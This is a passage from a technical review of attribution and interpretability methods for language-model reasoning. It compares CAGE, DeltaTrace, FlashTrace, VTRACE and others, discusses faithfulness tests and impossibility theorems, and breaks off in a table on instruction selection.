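Here $\mathbf{I}$ is the identity matrix. The series ends after finitely many terms, because every route moves forward through a finite text. In the example with two question tokens, no route has more than two edges. With the columns in the order A, B, reasoning token, answer, the answer's row of $\mathbf{Y}$ is

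$$(0.05,\ 0.15,\ 0.8,\ 0) + (0.72,\ 0.08,\ 0,\ 0) = (0.77,\ 0.23,\ 0.8,\ 0)$$

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen 3 models with 4 and 8 billion. They scored whole sentences to save computation. They combined CAGE with five attribution methods, including integrated gradients and the removal of single sentences, and compared each combination with the method alone, which counts only the prompt's direct influence on the output.

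The experiments used three datasets. One contains school maths problems with irrelevant sentences inserted between the useful ones. Another, MorehopQA, contains questions that require combining facts from a long passage and then reasoning about the result. The third requires the model to list three of nine facts from its prompt. In one of the maths problems, ordinary scoring gave too little weight to two sentences that the model needed for its answer, and CAGE recovered both.

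The paper's summary reports that CAGE improves attribution faithfulness, with average gains of up to 40%. However, the 40% figure is for a different measure, attribution coverage, on the maths problems. Coverage is the proportion of necessary sentences whose share of the total score is between half and one and a half times an equal share. It is therefore higher when a method spreads influence evenly over the sentences a person would need. If a model relied on those sentences very unevenly, a faithful method would have low coverage.

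The better evidence on attribution faithfulness comes from deletion tests, which remove high-scoring sentences and measure how much less probable the original output becomes. CAGE's average improvement was 16% on the maths problems and 11% on the other two datasets. It beat ordinary scoring in all 120 comparisons, but sometimes by a small margin. In one case, it scored 0.184 against 0.185, where lower is better.

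CAGE also depends on the quality of the scores it starts from. Integrated gradients gave poor scores for Llama 3 8B, and following them along more routes did not improve coverage of the necessary sentences. Coverage was 16.0% with ordinary scoring and 15.1% with CAGE.

### Testing the graph's assumptions

Multiplying shares along a route assumes that influence passes on proportionally, which can fail when a reasoning text repeats itself. If "tails" appears twice and either mention is enough to determine the answer, leave-one-out removal gives both a score of zero, as it did for "dull" and "boring" in the film review. Because the remaining scores must sum to 1, another token with a tiny effect, perhaps a comma, could receive a share of nearly 1. The route from "flips" through "tails" to the answer would disappear from the graph. Walker and Ewetz acknowledge that the graph is an abstraction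 and does not describe the model's internal computation.

Replacing negative scores with zero removes evidence against an answer, and it can also remove evidence for one. Suppose a word in the question makes a mistaken step less likely, and that step makes the final answer less likely. The word indirectly supports the answer, but the graph contains neither edge because both scores are negative.

Walker and Ewetz discard negative scores because keeping them made the calculation unstable. In one example, the totals changed sign repeatedly and grew so large that important sentences no longer stood out. They also tested looser versions of the rules on 100 MorehopQA examples with Qwen 3 8B. When the scores came from removing sentences, the deletion result (lower is better) was 0.186 with both rules, 0.212 without the rule that weights sum to 1, and 0.214 without either rule. But when the scores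 combined attention and integrated gradients, dropping the sum rule slightly improved the result, from 0.351 to 0.346. The rules help stabilise some attribution methods, but these results don't show that influence in a model is always positive.

The sum rule is the most serious problem for the comparison of prompting styles, because it fixes the prompt's total influence on each token the model writes at 1. The first token can draw only on the prompt, so its prompt shares sum to 1. Each later token draws on both the prompt and earlier written tokens, whose influence traces back entirely to the prompt, so its total must also be 1.

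In the coin-flip table, the word "flips" changed the probability of "no" by 0.10 under standard prompting and by 0.8 under chain-of-thought prompting. An attribution graph would give the prompt a total influence of 1 in both cases, so CAGE cannot show whether one prompting style relies on the question more than the other. It can show how influence is divided among the words of the prompt, including whether the relevant tokens get a larger share than the rest, which the published plots from 2023 do not show.

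*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) takes a response that the model has already written and compares its log-probability after the original prompt with its log-probability after a prompt in which neutral markers replace selected words. It then divides the difference among those words. The method keeps both positive and negative scores, which add up to the measured difference rather than to a fixed total.

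These totals still don't compare the two prompting styles fairly. If the scores explain the whole response, a long reasoning text adds many more log-probabilities to the total than a short answer does. A question word could then score highly because it made the exact wording of the reasoning more likely, even if other wordings would have led to the same answer. If the scores explain the answer alone, the reasoning text stays fixed, so the scores measure only direct influence.

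### Following influence backwards

CAGE requires scores for every part of the response, which takes a lot of computation when the reasoning text is long. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* that explaining a single 5,000-token response with integrated gradients can take more than 10 hours. Their method, FlashTrace, works backwards from the answer in a few steps, or hops. It first scores all the text before the answer. On the next hop, it explains the reasoning tokens as a group, giving more weight to those that scored highly on the previous hop. Each hop takes about as much computation as running the model once over the text, and they report that FlashTrace is more than 130 times faster than existing methods.

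Pan and colleagues also measured how written reasoning affects ordinary attribution scores. Qwen3 8B had to find several pieces of information scattered through a long text, and it answered correctly both with and without reasoning. They used AttnLRP, an attribution method that takes a single backward pass, to explain the final answer. As the reasoning became longer, its share of the total attribution score rose from about 80% to over 90%.

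They also ranked the input tokens by score and measured what share of the truly important ones were in the top tenth. With reasoning, this share fell from 26% to below 10%. The ranking excluded the reasoning text, so dividing every input score by the same number would not have changed it. The reasoning must therefore have changed which input tokens scored highest, as well as any effect it had on the scores overall. This counts against explaining the lower scores from 2023 as plain dilution, in which each word keeps its relative importance.

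However, single-pass methods can sometimes find the relevant words in the input despite the reasoning text. Liang and colleagues reran several methods on Qwen3 8B, including on a task that requires following a variable through a series of assignments. With scores taken at the answer, AttnLRP and Information Flow Routes, neither of which uses recursion, recovered on average 79.0% and 79.4% of the relevant input tokens. FlashTrace recovered 76.6% with three hops. Each method could select between 10% and 30% of the input in these tests, so the percentages are not directly comparable with those from Pan and colleagues.

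FlashTrace did better than both single-pass methods on most of the 13 tasks in Liang and colleagues' deletion tests, including competition maths. On HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several passages, it had a better deletion result but recovered all the supporting facts less often (75.0% of cases, against 85.4% for Information Flow Routes). Liang and colleagues were promoting a rival to FlashTrace, but their results suggest that the value of extra hops depends on the task and the measure. Pan and colleagues say that their scores measure how much of a token's information reaches the answer, not its direct causal effect.

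Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, follow all routes at once, as CAGE does, in models that read both images and text. Their method, VTRACE, starts from a matrix $\widehat{\mathbf{W}}$ of direct scores and computes

$$\mathbf{R} = (\mathbf{I} - \gamma \widehat{\mathbf{W}})^{-1} - \mathbf{I}$$

where $\gamma$ sets how much longer routes count. When $\gamma$ is 1, this is algebraically the same sum as CAGE's, applied to differently scaled scores. VTRACE divides the whole matrix by its largest entry and does not make each row sum to 1.

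In one example, a police officer's cap was important evidence for the model's response. Its image patch ranked 164th out of 176 by direct influence, 51st when the calculation included only the strongest route through the reasoning, and 2nd when it included every route. Many weak routes together carried much of the cap's influence, though no single one did. In a test that ranked image patches and words together, leaving out the indirect routes worsened the deletion result from 0.187 to 0.273.

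VTRACE doesn't give a common scale for comparing prompting styles either, even though it does not fix total influence at 1. Its scores depend on the largest direct score in each text, and a longer reasoning text can raise them just by adding routes. Like CAGE, it discards negative contributions.

*How Does Reasoning Flow?* (2026) introduces a related method that builds a graph from attention weights and traces the routes that lead to the answer. The paper states that attention does not fully explain a model's reasoning.

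Tang, Barke and Agarwal (2026), in *Tokengeist*, apply the same idea to long conversations in which a model uses outside tools. Their method finds the earlier turns that most influenced a claim, then repeats the search for each of those turns until it reaches something the user or the system supplied. In one airline conversation, the model says that the customer's insurance will provide a full refund. Ordinary scoring points to the turn just before, which confirms the cancellation but doesn't mention insurance. Their method traces the claim back to the model's earlier decision that the customer was eligible, and then to the health reason the customer gave.

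Across four models, ordinary scoring found 11–38% of the original sources, and the recursive version found 82–94%. But Tang and colleagues also tried a version that used only text similarity, without examining a model's internal states. With recursion, it still found 80.7% of the sources in one set of conversations and 76.5% in the other, though it was much worse at identifying the links between turns. A method can therefore find where information first appeared without showing that the model relied on it. Other language models also supplied most of the annotations that defined the correct sources, so the percentages measure agreement with those annotations.

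Tokengeist cannot separate direct from indirect influence within a single chain-of-thought response. It treats each turn as one unit, so the reasoning text and the answer belong to the same node.

### Resampling the reasoning text

All of these methods analyse a response that the model has already written. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, distinguish effects within one such text from effects across all the texts a model might write. They study effects within a single text by removing one sentence or step at a time and measuring how the probabilities of the later ones change. Studying effects across texts requires generating new reasoning, which they say takes significantly more computation.

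How much influence passes through the reasoning can't be measured from one text, because it depends on what the model would have answered after writing something else. The probabilities of all possible reasoning texts sum to 1, so making one text more likely makes others less likely. If every text leads to the same answer, these changes don't affect it. For example, adding "please" to a question might make the model begin its reasoning with "Certainly", and an attribution graph could trace influence from "please" through "Certainly" to the answer. But if the model would have reached the same answer without "Certainly", the total influence of "please" on the answer is zero.

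To measure total influence, a researcher can change a word in the question, let the model write new reasoning many times, and compare the answers with those to the original question. The researcher can also combine one version of the question with reasoning that the model wrote for the other. Suppose the average probabilities of "no" are as follows:

| Question the model sees when it answers | Reasoning text written for "Ana flips it" | Reasoning text written for "Ana leaves it alone" |
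|---|---|---|
| Ana flips it | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Ana leaves it alone | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The total influence of the change is $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$. Changing only the question and keeping the original reasoning lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.8, a direct effect of 0.1. Then replacing the reasoning lowers it from 0.8 to 0.1, a further drop of 0.7.

The split between the direct effect and the effect through the reasoning depends on whether the question or the reasoning is replaced first. Replacing the reasoning first lowers the probability by 0.6, which leaves 0.2 for the direct effect. The mixed cases also pair a question with reasoning that contradicts it, which the model would rarely see in normal use. The total of 0.8 avoids both problems because it compares only matching pairs.

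This total is a difference in probability, so it means the same thing under both prompting styles, unlike the shares in an attribution graph. Under standard prompting, a researcher can read the probability of a one-token answer from a single run of the model, but chain-of-thought prompting requires an average over many reasoning texts. With 100 sampled answers to each version of the question and a probability near one half, the standard error of the difference is about 0.07, so a real difference of 0.10 would be hard to tell from zero. The researcher would also need new samples for every word tested.

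Resampling would also show whether the model responds correctly to the change. Changing "flips" to "leaves it alone" should reverse the answer, while changing Ana's name should not. If chain-of-thought prompting increased the effect of the first change but not the second, the model would be making better use of the relevant words, even if their direct scores had fallen. Wu and colleagues generated new reasoning texts in their repeated runs but did not change the questions.

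## How far attribution scores can be trusted

Attribution faithfulness is how well attribution scores match what a model's output depends on. Nobody fully knows what a large model's output depends on, so researchers test faithfulness indirectly. They remove high-scoring words, plant evidence in a known place, or check whether the scores change when they scramble the model's weights.

### Deleting and restoring words

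A deletion test masks tokens in order from highest to lowest score and records the probability of the original output at each step. If the ranking is faithful, the probability should fall early, so a smaller area under the curve is better. Suppose a prompt has four tokens and the output's probability, rescaled to run from 1 to 0, goes 1, 0.3, 0.1, 0, 0 as the tokens are masked. The area is 0.225. A worse ranking of the same tokens might give 1, 1, 0.9, 0.7, 0 and an area of 0.775. An insertion test starts with every token masked and restores the highest-scoring ones first, so a larger area is better.

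Redundant words affect the deletion and insertion tests differently. If either "dull" or "boring" is enough to make a film review's label negative, masking one doesn't change the label, so the deletion curve starts flat no matter how good the ranking is. But restoring one to a blank review is enough to produce the negative label, so the insertion curve rises immediately.

A more serious problem is that a half-deleted prompt is unlike the text the model was trained on. The deletion test that Liang and colleagues used for DeltaTrace replaces each masked token with a marker that normally comes at the end of a text. The original response may become improbable just because a question full of these markers no longer makes sense. A method can then do well on the test by picking words that the sentence needs to make sense. Plausible replacement words would keep the text natural, but they add evidence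 of their own. For example, replacing "dull" with "lively" supports the opposite label.

The test also replaces each point on the curve with the lowest score so far. If masking one word drops the score to 0.2 and masking the next raises it to 0.8, the curve stays at 0.2, so the ranking gets full credit for a drop that may have been an accident.

### Planting the evidence

Researchers can avoid deleting text by writing a prompt in which only one passage supplies the answer. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, hid a password for an invented place in up to 10,000 tokens of unrelated text and asked for it at the end. After checking that the model answered correctly, they measured the share of the total attribution score that went to the relevant text, which they define as the system prompt, the password sentence and the question.

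The task is artificial, because the model only has to copy a word. A method that finds a password might still fail on a maths problem that requires combining several numbers. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their test mainly covers retrieval. The test also counts every token of the system prompt as relevant, including an instruction to be a helpful chatbot, which has no obvious bearing on the password.

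### Scrambling the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether attribution scores depend on what a model has learned. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random values, layer by layer from the output back, and recalculated the scores. Guided backpropagation, a method that discards negative values while computing gradients, produced the same picture whether the network was randomized or trained. Its pictures also looked much like those of an edge detector, a program that finds outlines without training. Plain gradients passed the test because they changed substantially when the weights were randomized.

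After the model's weights were scrambled, the outline of the bird in a test photograph was still visible in the scores from gradient times input and integrated gradients. Both methods multiply by the input, so a black pixel scores zero whatever the weights are. The ranking of pixels by absolute score also stayed similar, but the rank correlation between signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

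This matters for the 2023 study because Wu and colleagues averaged absolute scores, so their gradient-times-input results rely on the part of the score that survived scrambling in the image tests. Text has no black background, but a token with a large embedding could similarly get a large absolute score in almost any model. The gradient norm avoids this problem because it does not multiply by the input.

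Later work questioned how much these checks show. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the data. When each image contained several objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation did as well on the checks as plain gradients. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that, on images, every method that left the gradients unmodified was sensitive to scrambling. Even when a method passes, its scores can be wrong about which words matter, because passing shows only that the scores depend on the weights.

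To help explain the lower scores under chain-of-thought prompting, researchers could randomise GPT-J's layers and recompute the scores for both kinds of prompt. If the scores still fell in the longer prompt, the model's architecture and the length of the text would be enough to produce the fall, without anything the model had learned.

### Disagreement between methods

Krishna and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 of them had often seen attribution methods disagree about the same prediction. The team then compared six methods. For a neural network that classified defendants by their risk of reoffending, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for some predictions.

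Plain gradients agreed with a smoothed version of themselves, and gradient times input agreed with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. Some of this disagreement is expected, because the two pairs measure different things. It becomes a problem when someone treats both rankings as answers to the vague question of which features mattered.

Wu and colleagues used one method from each group, and both gave lower scores under chain-of-thought prompting, so the drop isn't limited to one group. But the methods aren't independent. Both start from the same gradient, so anything that shrinks gradients in a longer prompt will tend to lower both scores.

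*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes letting developers control how much attribution methods disagree about a model when they train it. That could make explanations easier to use, but two methods can agree and both be unfaithful. Retraining also changes the model, so it doesn't help explain an existing one.

### Attention as explanation

In 2019, Jain and Wallace argued that attention is not explanation. They worked mainly with recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one word at a time. According to *Improving Prediction Performance and Model Interpretability through Attention Mechanisms* (2023), they found that words with large attention weights did not necessarily have large gradient scores. They also searched for very different attention weights that would leave the prediction almost unchanged, and argued that if such alternatives exist, the original weights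 cannot explain the prediction.

Different attention weights can easily give the same output when several words carry the same information. Suppose an attention head gives two words the weights 0.9 and 0.1, and each word supplies the value 2. The head's output is $0.9 \times 2 + 0.1 \times 2 = 2$, and swapping the weights gives 2 again.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that the search treated the attention weights as separate from the parameters that compute them. The trained model might never produce the weights that a researcher inserts by hand. They also argued that attention can be one explanation of a prediction without being the only one. The comparison with gradients is also inconclusive, because a low correlation doesn't show which measure is unfaithful. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) notes that both sides relied mainly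 on experiments and cites a later review that found that whether attention explains a prediction depends heavily on the task.

Zhang and colleagues provide more recent evidence that attention affects answers. They put three contradictory passwords in one prompt, and the model favoured the first. They then raised the matching scores, which the model turns into attention weights, for the sentence containing the second password. The probability of that password rose from about 14% to about 40%, and it became the model's answer. Changing attention can therefore change an answer, but this doesn't show that the weights in an ordinary run measure how much each word contributed. The comparisons of attention in newer models, on instructions and on tables, have the same limitation.

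According to *Order in the Court* (2021), Bastings and Filippova asked why researchers worry about the faithfulness of attention when other attribution scores already exist. Those scores would be a good reason to drop attention if they were reliable, but the simplest gradient scores are unreliable on current language models.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that some widely used methods can do no better than guessing at predicting how a model responds to a change in its input. Their main theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up a separate function of each input, each input gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated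 gradients have both properties, and so does SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values.

A model with one input shows how these methods can fail. Completeness requires the score to equal the output at the actual input minus the output at the baseline. Suppose the baseline is 0 and the actual input is 1. One model's output always equals its input. Another model's output rises from 0 to 1.2 as the input goes from 0 to 0.8, then falls in a straight line, reaching 1 when the input is 1 and continuing to fall beyond that. Both models get a score of 1, even though a small further increase in the input would raise the first model's output and lower the second's.

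The theorem extends this to many inputs. It assumes that the input can vary continuously around its actual value and that the baseline has some weight outside the range of interest. It also assumes that the model could be any of a rich set of functions, which may behave in any way inside that range and continue in straight pieces outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size can represent such functions. Under these assumptions, any rule that uses only the scores to decide between two ways the model might behave satisfies

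$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Sensitivity here is the worst-case probability of detecting a behaviour when the model has it, and specificity is the worst-case probability of ruling it out when the model doesn't. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, which already reaches the limit.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that trained models resemble the counterexamples. Bilodeau and colleagues also tested networks trained on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients did much better than guessing on some of the tabular tasks, but no method did so on images. The experiments did not include language models.

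The theorem does not apply to the scores in the 2023 study, because they are not complete. Plain gradients still correctly identify whether an output is sensitive to a small enough change in an input, but replacing "flips" with "keeps" is a large change, so this guarantee does not cover it.

The other way is to change the input and run the model again. Suppose that the output cannot change faster than $L$ times the change in the input, and that a researcher wants to detect an effect of at least $\varepsilon$ within a range $\delta$. After $n$ random trials, the probability of detecting it is at least

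$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the bracket is 0.6, so five trials give a probability of 92%. The number of trials needed rises steeply when several inputs can change together. For ten inputs, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a probability above 90% takes roughly 20,000 trials. Testing one chosen replacement for one word takes far less computation, because it only requires comparing the answers before and after.

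Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of functions that the model could be. If the model could be any differentiable function, its gradient at one point is not informative, because the function could behave in almost any way a short distance away. The gradient becomes informative if the function's slope and curvature are limited, or if the explanation is known to hold throughout a region.

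Score stability therefore has some value even if it does not explain accuracy, because scores that stay the same across several wordings describe the model's behaviour on more than one input. But those wordings are only a few separate inputs, and the guarantee requires an explanation that holds everywhere in a region.

Inputs that vary together can make attribution scores unreliable even in simple models. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) describes a lending model retrained 20 times with different random seeds. SHAP can rank income first in about half of the runs and the ratio of debt to income first in the other half. The 2023 comparison of prompting styles avoids this problem by using the same weights for both styles, but the lending example is a reason not to assume that another model would show the same pattern. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves an impossibility result for very simple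 functions with one group of correlated inputs and proposes scoring groups of inputs instead. In a maths problem, that could mean scoring "three times as many" as one unit.

### Results on current language models

Gradient scores did poorly on the password test. The table shows the results for a version of Mistral with 7 billion parameters. The two middle columns give the percentages that Zhang and colleagues report. The last two are calculated from those percentages and compare the average score of a relevant token with that of any other token.

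| Method | Share on relevant text, 1,000 tokens | Share on relevant text, 10,000 tokens | Relevant token against other token, 1,000 tokens | Relevant token against other token, 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same score for every token | 7.2% | 0.7% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gradient norm | 10.2% | 1.2% | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Gradient times input | 13.6% | 1.8% | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| AT2 | 20.4% | 5.6% | 3.3 | 8.2 |
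| Attention Bias Optimization | 45.3% | 15.4% | 10.7 | 25.2 |

AT2 fits a linear model to estimate each token's influence. Attention Bias Optimization (ABO), Zhang and colleagues' own method, looks for small increases in attention to particular tokens that would make the answer more probable. A token's score is the size of its increase.

The last two columns show that every method distinguished relevant tokens from the rest at least as well in longer prompts as in shorter ones, although the gradient norm barely distinguished them at either length. The relevant text's share fell because there was ten times as much text in total. These results cast doubt on Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that existing methods become much less accurate as prompts get longer.

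The gradient norm did better in another of their tests, in which Qwen3-14B answered questions after the lowest-scoring tokens were removed from a long text. With half the tokens removed, accuracy was 79.6% using the gradient norm and 81.7% using ABO, against 45.5% when every token had the same score. With 95% removed, accuracy was 10.1% using the gradient norm and 51.2% using ABO. So the gradient norm worked for finding much of the useless text but not for picking out the few most important words.

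DeltaTrace divides the effect of masking among the masked words. It runs the model on the prompt with and without masking, and uses each operation's average slope between the two runs instead of its slope at the actual input. For the redundant words "dull" and "boring", the input to the capped sum rises from 0 to 2 and its output rises from 0 to 1. The average slope is 0.5, so each word scores 0.5, whereas the gradient gives each word 0.

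The scores keep their signs, so they can separate words that support a response from words that oppose it. In one example, the text names both a playwright and a composer, and the question asks who wrote the play. Absolute scores would show only that both names affected the response.

On Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace had the best deletion result on 10 of 13 tasks. This advantage is partly built in, because its scores divide up the effect of the same end-of-text markers that the deletion test uses. Finding known evidence is a more independent test, and DeltaTrace did best on 10 of the 11 tasks that measured it. Some of those results were still poor. In prompts that asked for eight hidden items, the top tenth of tokens by DeltaTrace score contained 13.6% of the evidence, compared with about 10% for a random tenth. A method that masked parts of the prompt separately found 1.0%.

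The best method depends on the test:

| Test | Model | Best result | Next best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden password in 10,000 tokens, share of score on relevant text | Mistral 7B | ABO, 15.4% | AT2, 5.6% |
| Accuracy after removing 95% of tokens | Qwen3-14B | ABO, 51.2% | AT2, 36.2% |
| Deletion on competition maths (lower is better) | Qwen3-8B | DeltaTrace, 0.232 | FlashTrace, 0.349 |
| Deletion with eight hidden items (lower is better) | Qwen3-8B | FlashTrace, 0.352 | Information Flow Routes, 0.371 |
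| Following a variable, evidence found | Qwen3-8B | DeltaTrace, 87.8% | Information Flow Routes, 79.4% |
| HotpotQA, questions with all supporting facts found | Qwen3-8B | AttnLRP, 87.5% | DeltaTrace and Information Flow Routes, 85.4% |

The difference on HotpotQA is one question out of 48. On a newer model, Qwen3.5-9B, DeltaTrace found all the supporting facts for 95.8% of those questions and FlashTrace for 58.3%. Liang and colleagues did not test ABO, and Zhang and colleagues did not test DeltaTrace, so these results don't show which method is best overall. Each group reports that its own method did best on most of its tests.

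### Comparing prompts of different lengths

Even a faithful method can give a misleading comparison of standard and chain-of-thought prompting, because scores from prompts of different lengths have no common unit. A token's gradient norm depends on all the other text in the prompt. Turning the scores into shares of a total doesn't help, because the total covers different text in each prompt. In the password test, the relevant text's share of the total gradient norm fell from 10.2% to 1.2%, even though a relevant token's advantage over the others hardly changed.

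Dividing by the average score of the other tokens works in the password test because nearly all the other text is irrelevant. But reasoning text often repeats the numbers and names in the question, so its tokens may score highly too. The question's relevant words would then look less important by comparison, even if the model were using the same information from the reasoning text instead.

A fairer comparison would use only the words of the question, which are the same under both prompting styles. Researchers could divide the average score of the relevant words by the average score of the question's other words. Anything that shrinks all of these scores by the same factor would cancel out. This ratio would still miss any influence that passes through the reasoning text.

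### What human labels of relevance measure

Human labels show which words a person would use to answer a question, but a model may use others. Yin and Neubig wrote rules to mark the words that determine a sentence's grammar. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", the rule marks "teenagers" as the reason for "themselves". They tested GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-Neo with 2.7 billion, the same sizes as the two smaller models in the 2023 study. Ordinary attribution scores did not always match the marked words better than random numbers, although contrastive scores usually did.

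A poor match could mean that the scores were unfaithful, but faithful scores could also match poorly. "Many" and "were" are also plural, and a model could choose "themselves" based on either word. Faithful scores would then highlight a word that the rule leaves out, and the test would count this as an error.

The same uncertainty applies to the tokens that Wu and colleagues chose as relevant. Under standard prompting, GPT-J classified film reviews no better than chance, so it was probably not using words such as "bland" as a person would. If it largely ignored "bland", a low score for that word would be faithful.

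Replacing each word of a question in turn and sampling new answers would show which words the model uses. Researchers could then check whether those words match the human labels more closely under chain-of-thought prompting than under standard prompting.

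## Use of the question in correct and incorrect reasoning

Researchers can also use attribution scores to compare correct and incorrect answers when the model writes out its reasoning for both. In *Instance-adaptive Zero-shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2024) found higher scores for information flow from the question when the answer was correct. This difference can't by itself explain why chain-of-thought prompting beats standard prompting, because both groups contain written reasoning. It could help explain why written reasoning succeeds on some questions and fails on others, but only if the flow contributes to correct answers and doesn't just accompany them.

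### Averaging scores into flows

Yuan and colleagues add an instruction, such as "Let's think step by step", after each question. The text before the answer then has three parts: the question, the instruction and the reasoning text. In every attention head, they multiply each attention weight by its gradient and take the absolute value, but they use the gradient of the cross-entropy loss and not of a logit. For an answer token with probability $p$, this loss is $-\log p$, so it falls as the answer becomes more probable. If $S_{t,j}$ is the score for position $t$ drawing on an earlier position $j$, the flow from one part of the text, $U$, to a later part, $W$, is the average score over all pairs of tokens:

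$$F_{U \to W} = \frac{1}{|U|\,|W|} \sum_{t \in W} \sum_{j \in U} S_{t,j}$$

They compute three flows this way: from question to instruction, from question to reasoning text, and from instruction to reasoning text. Each estimates how much the final answer depends on information passed from the first part to the second. For the flow from question to instruction, this is the information that the model's vectors at the instruction's words received from the question.

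Because of the absolute value, a flow can be high whether the information supports or opposes the answer. The average also depends on length. A 50-token question and a 100-token reasoning text form 5,000 pairs. Doubling the length of the reasoning text doubles the number of pairs, which halves the flow if the total score stays the same. Incorrect cases could therefore have lower flows just because their reasoning texts are longer.

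### Higher flows in correct answers

Yuan and colleagues sampled 50 correct and 50 incorrect cases from GSM8K, using Qwen-14B. All three average flows were higher in the correct cases. In those cases, the flow from question to instruction peaked sharply in the early layers. The flow from question to reasoning text was lower and fairly even across layers in both groups. They interpret this to mean that the model first gathers the question's meaning at the instruction, then draws on both the question and the instruction while reasoning. They report no error bars.

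Wu and colleagues found lower scores under chain-of-thought prompting than under standard prompting. This is compatible with the finding that scores are higher in correct reasoning than in incorrect reasoning. Both would hold if, for example, the average score were 10 under standard prompting, 3 in correct reasoning and 2 in incorrect reasoning.

However, a higher flow does not always go with a correct answer. In *Improving Complex Reasoning with Dynamic Prompt Corruption*, Fan, Xie and colleagues (2025) studied soft prompts, which are trained vectors placed before a question in place of a worded instruction. They compared 50 correct and 50 incorrect cases and found that the flow from the soft prompt to the second half of the reasoning was lower in the correct ones. In models that read images, *TRAM* (2026) found no consistent difference in how strongly correct and incorrect reasoning depended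 on the image. For one of its two models, Qwen3-VL-4B, the attribution scores could be higher when the reasoning was wrong.

*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) tracked the influence scores of different image regions through 1,500 successful and 1,500 unsuccessful reasoning texts from such models. The scores shifted less in the successful texts, which resembles the link that Wu and colleagues proposed between steady scores and correct answers. But a hard problem could make the scores shift more and also lead the model to a wrong answer, without either causing the other.

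### Easier questions

The same objection applies to the maths results. Yuan and colleagues did not pair their correct and incorrect cases by question, so the correct group probably contained easier problems.

Direct evidence that difficulty affects flow comes from *Concise and Organized Perception Facilitates Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2023), which made logic problems harder for Llama 2 13B by shuffling the premises or adding irrelevant ones. Across 1,200 samples, the flow from the correct starting premise to the first reasoning step was much lower in the harder versions. In a separate check on problems that need five steps, removing irrelevant premises and putting the rest in order raised accuracy from 35.9% to 71.9%. Disorder can therefore lower both flow and accuracy, but the correlation between them would look the same whether disorder lowers accuracy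 by reducing flow or in some other way.

A fairer comparison uses correct and incorrect reasoning about the same question. Two later studies in this section do that.

### Confidence and the gradient of the loss

Like the gradient of a probability, the gradient of the loss shrinks as the model becomes confident, even if the model uses the question in the same way. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, give the relation between this gradient and that of the log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$:

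$$\nabla(-\log p) = (1-p)\; \nabla\!\left(-\log \frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

The factor $1-p$ is 0.01 at a probability of 0.99 and 0.001 at 0.999, so two answers that both look almost certain can have scores that differ tenfold. Probabilities this high are common when the reasoning text before the answer already states the result, so a few less certain answers could dominate an average over 50 cases.

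If the model is usually more confident when it answers correctly, this factor lowers the flows in the correct cases. Yuan and colleagues found higher flows in those cases, so confidence can explain their result only if the model was more confident when it was wrong. Confidence could more easily explain the soft-prompt result of Fan and colleagues, who also used the cross-entropy loss. Greater confidence in the correct cases would lower the flow from the soft prompt even if the model relied on it just as much.

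Yu and colleagues trace a model's answers to training documents rather than to words in the prompt, but their experiments show how large the effect can be. In one test, scores based on the usual loss recovered only 1% of the relevant documents, while scores based on the log-odds recovered 35%. *GAUGE* (2026) recommends the logit of the predicted answer for the same reason. But *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) points out that the gradient of a single logit can change without any change in the loss. The log-odds avoids both problems. With only two possible answers, it is the difference between their logits, which is what contrastive scores explain.

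### Selecting instructions by flow

Yuan and colleagues also used the flows to choose among nine instructions, including "Let's think step by step", "Don't think. Just feel." and "It's a beautiful day." Their method scores each instruction with a weighted average of the three flows over selected layers and heads. One version tries the instructions in order and stops at the first whose score exceeds a threshold. The other runs all nine, keeps the three with the highest scores and takes their most common answer.

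They report that the method improves accuracy by 2 to 4% over the best single instruction for each task. In the main results, for Llama 3 8B and Qwen-14B on six datasets, the voting version gained 1.3 to 3.4 points. The threshold version did worse than the best single instruction in five of the twelve comparisons and was sensitive to the threshold. On GSM8K, Llama 3 8B scored 65.4% at the chosen threshold and 62.8% at one about 9% higher, while the best single instruction scored 64.5%.

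Results for Llama 3 8B on three datasets help separate the contribution of the scores from that of voting. The first row shows averages calculated from the published results for each instruction.

| How the instruction is chosen | MMLU | Causal Judgement | Tracking Shuffled Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the nine instructions | 43.4% | 8.4% | 22.8% |
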